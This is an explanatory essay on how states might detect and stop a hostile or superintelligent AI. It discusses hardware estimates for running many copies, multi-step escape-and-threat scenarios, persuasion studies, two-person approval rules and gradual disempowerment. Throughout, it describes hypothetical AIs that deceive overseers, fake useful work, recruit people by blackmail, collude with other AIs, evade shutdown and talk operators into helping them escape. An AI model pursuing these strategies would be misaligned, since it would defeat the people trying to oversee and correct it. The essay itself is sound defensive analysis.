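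Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that training the first AI with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The hardware that trained it could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, equivalent to about 300 million copies working for a year. These copies could earn money and rent hardware to run more copies.

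Proponents accept that people could switch off many of these AIs by attacking the few places that house most of the servers. So the AIs would need somewhere safe to run before anyone realised what they were doing. They might use deception, blackmail or sincere promises to recruit people who would rent buildings and servers in their own names. They might also stay on a company's machines and fake evidence of useful work.

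The world didn't have enough hardware for this at the start of 2026. Its 15 million H100-equivalents, at 40 per cent of top speed, could run about 60 million such copies if nobody used them for anything else. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would take about five years. But if capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year, there will be enough hardware for 300 million copies in less than two years. The computing power needed to run one copy is only a guess, and a tenfold error in it would change the number of copies tenfold.

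The argument also assumes that AIs from different developers would cooperate against people. They might if developers train them in similar ways. If their goals conflict, some might help people find the others.

In this scenario, the state's powers are most useful early, when nearly all the copies run in large data centres that governments can find. They become much less useful once some copies have a protected site, particularly in a country that refuses to help. Timely detection matters even more here than against a single agent, because the AIs would have strong reason to behave well until they were ready.

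### Whether one success is enough

Defenders against uncertain threats often use several imperfect layers, so that one catches what another misses. Some pessimists object that this fails if an attacker can win in a single domain that is sufficient for a takeover. For example, if an AI could take over with a biological weapon alone, excellent cybersecurity wouldn't stop it.

The claim is true almost by definition, since it covers only domains that are already sufficient. It is less clear that any domain would be sufficient against a state that can respond. One proposed example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless people obey. The AI would have to succeed at four steps in a row that require different skills.

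Suppose an AI's attack has four steps, each of which works 90 per cent of the time. The chance of completing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the state also has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the AI after each of the first three steps, the attack's chance of success falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.7³, or about 23 per cent. Levers that usually fail can still stop most attacks of this kind, as long as each step leaves time to use them.

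However, some attacks cannot be undone. If the AI has released a pathogen, shutting down its servers won't stop the spread, so the state needs barriers that work beforehand, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. If the AI threatens to fire a weapon again, it has to keep its access to the weapon. Cutting that access removes the threat, though it doesn't help the people already killed. Cutting off the AI therefore works better against attacks that need continuing control, such as running a botnet or extorting money, than against attacks that do all their damage at once.

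The same reasoning can also work against the attacker. An AI that can't run without electricity loses if the state cuts off all its electricity, however good it is at everything else. But the state has to cut the power at every site that holds a copy of the AI.

### An opponent far beyond any human

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that even hostile superintelligent agents would not necessarily be able to take over a well-prepared world. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services that do limited tasks, rather than a single agent with its own goals. These services could be superhuman at finding software flaws or designing vaccines while people decided how to use them. If a hostile AI appeared after the world had used these services to build extensive defences, it would face opponents of similar ability.

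The defenders in Drexler's argument restrict what their AI does without making it less capable. His argument is therefore a good reason to think that a restricted AI might be enough, but not that a much weaker one would be. The argument also requires the defences to be in place before the hostile AI appears.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer (who also studied global shutdowns for RAND) and Heitzenrater look for barriers that might hold even against a much more intelligent opponent. They hypothesize that limits in computation, information theory and the manipulation of physical things allow people to build safeguards that are reliable enough, though not perfect.

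In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that a superintelligence called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan gains abilities, Alice and Bob add protections. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment against electromagnetic leaks, and use encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. If the message has six letters, one possible key would decode it as ATTACK and another, equally likely, as DEFEND. However intelligent AIvan is, it can't work out which is right, so it has to steal the key or get it from someone who knows it.

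Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect such measures to take up the AI's time, computing power or energy and to make it more likely that somebody notices. That would help the state, because all its levers depend on somebody noticing.

Critics of the RAND work reply that human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reached computers that had no internet connection. An AI can get round both encryption and shielding by tricking an employee. The critics also think RAND's approach needs repeated testing that could take years, and that people may not have that long if AI improves quickly. Protecting a message is far easier than protecting every weapon, water supply, power station and self-driving car that an AI might use, let alone preparing for weapons nobody has invented.

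Even so, the critics see one large advantage in stopping an AI at the point where it tries to do harm. This approach would work against anyone's AI, including an open-weight model whose safeguards a criminal had removed.

A state probably can't protect a whole society as carefully as Alice and Bob protect their message. It could protect a much shorter list, including the controls of weapons and the switches that cut power to data centres. The RAND hypothesis is more plausible for these, and protecting them would keep the levers available for longer. The levers would still lose their value once the AI could supply itself with power and hardware, and nobody knows how soon a superintelligence could do that.

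### Persuading the people who operate the levers

Using these advantages usually requires people, such as a judge to sign an order, an engineer to close an account, or an electrician to open a switch. An AI that can't break into a system may be able to persuade someone to help it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement minus the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

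| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind it.

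The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the conditions tested, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

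The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations. This fading might matter a lot in an election campaign, but an AI would need to mislead a guard or an engineer for only a few minutes.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can change opinions and prompt small donations. They are much weaker evidence that it could make an engineer ignore a court order, because the participants had volunteered to chat with strangers and none risked a job or a prison sentence. An informal game came closer to testing this. One person played a confined AI and tried to talk another, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. The person playing the AI often won, but a game is a poor guide to how people behave when the danger is real.

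The results suggest that an agency could defend itself by accepting requests only on a short form, with a delay before anyone acts on them. This would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found, although ordinary fraudsters deceive people in short messages too. Training staff to argue with an AI is unlikely to be enough, since eight hours of coaching did not close the gap.

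Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to approve an action. If an AI can approach 100 operators and has an independent 1 per cent chance of persuading each, it has about a 63 per cent chance of persuading at least one. If it had to persuade both members of any one of 100 pairs, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. In practice, an argument that works on one person may well work on a colleague, so the benefit would be smaller.

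The same rule can help the AI if the state applies it to shutdowns. An AI that wants a data centre to stay on would then need to persuade only one of the two people to refuse. It may be better to let either of them cut the power, since a mistaken shutdown can usually be reversed, but require both to restore it.

An AI with money could hire people through a front company to rent servers or collect equipment, so it may not need to persuade anyone. The people it hired might never learn who their employer was. The server provider's identity check would find a real person with a real bank account, but police could question that person or threaten to prosecute them.

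### When AI runs the infrastructure

Replacing human operators with AI would remove the people an opponent might persuade, but also the people who might refuse an improper order or notice that something was wrong.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI attacking them. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of countries that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. They expect competition to push states towards AI anyway, because a country that relied on people for defence or administration might fall behind one that didn't.

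For a state that wants to stop a hostile AI, the same change could undermine three of the conditions. Suppose AI systems handle complaints at the hosting company, check payments at the bank and balance supply on the grid. An opponent that compromised those systems could block the state's orders or have false ones carried out. It could also hide activity that officials needed to see. If all three companies used the same model, turning it off might stop the bank and the grid as well as the opponent. The state would still own the power station, but might be unable to run it safely without AI.

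Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a related danger from people in power. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society, but AIs that replaced them could be loyal to a single person. An automated system for shutting down data centres might work very quickly against a rogue AI, but a president could use it just as quickly to silence an opponent's companies, and no engineer would be in a position to refuse.

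It is uncertain how soon any of this could happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies uninterrupted AI progress as a shared assumption. Governments and companies can also choose which roles to keep for people. But Kulveit and colleagues think those who resist automation will come under pressure from competitors who don't, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

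A state could at least keep a few means of control that work without AI. For example, a grid operator could train staff to disconnect a large data centre by hand, using paper maps and a separate telephone line, and have them practise every year. This training would cost money even in years without an emergency, so a company under pressure to cut costs would probably stop it unless the law required it.
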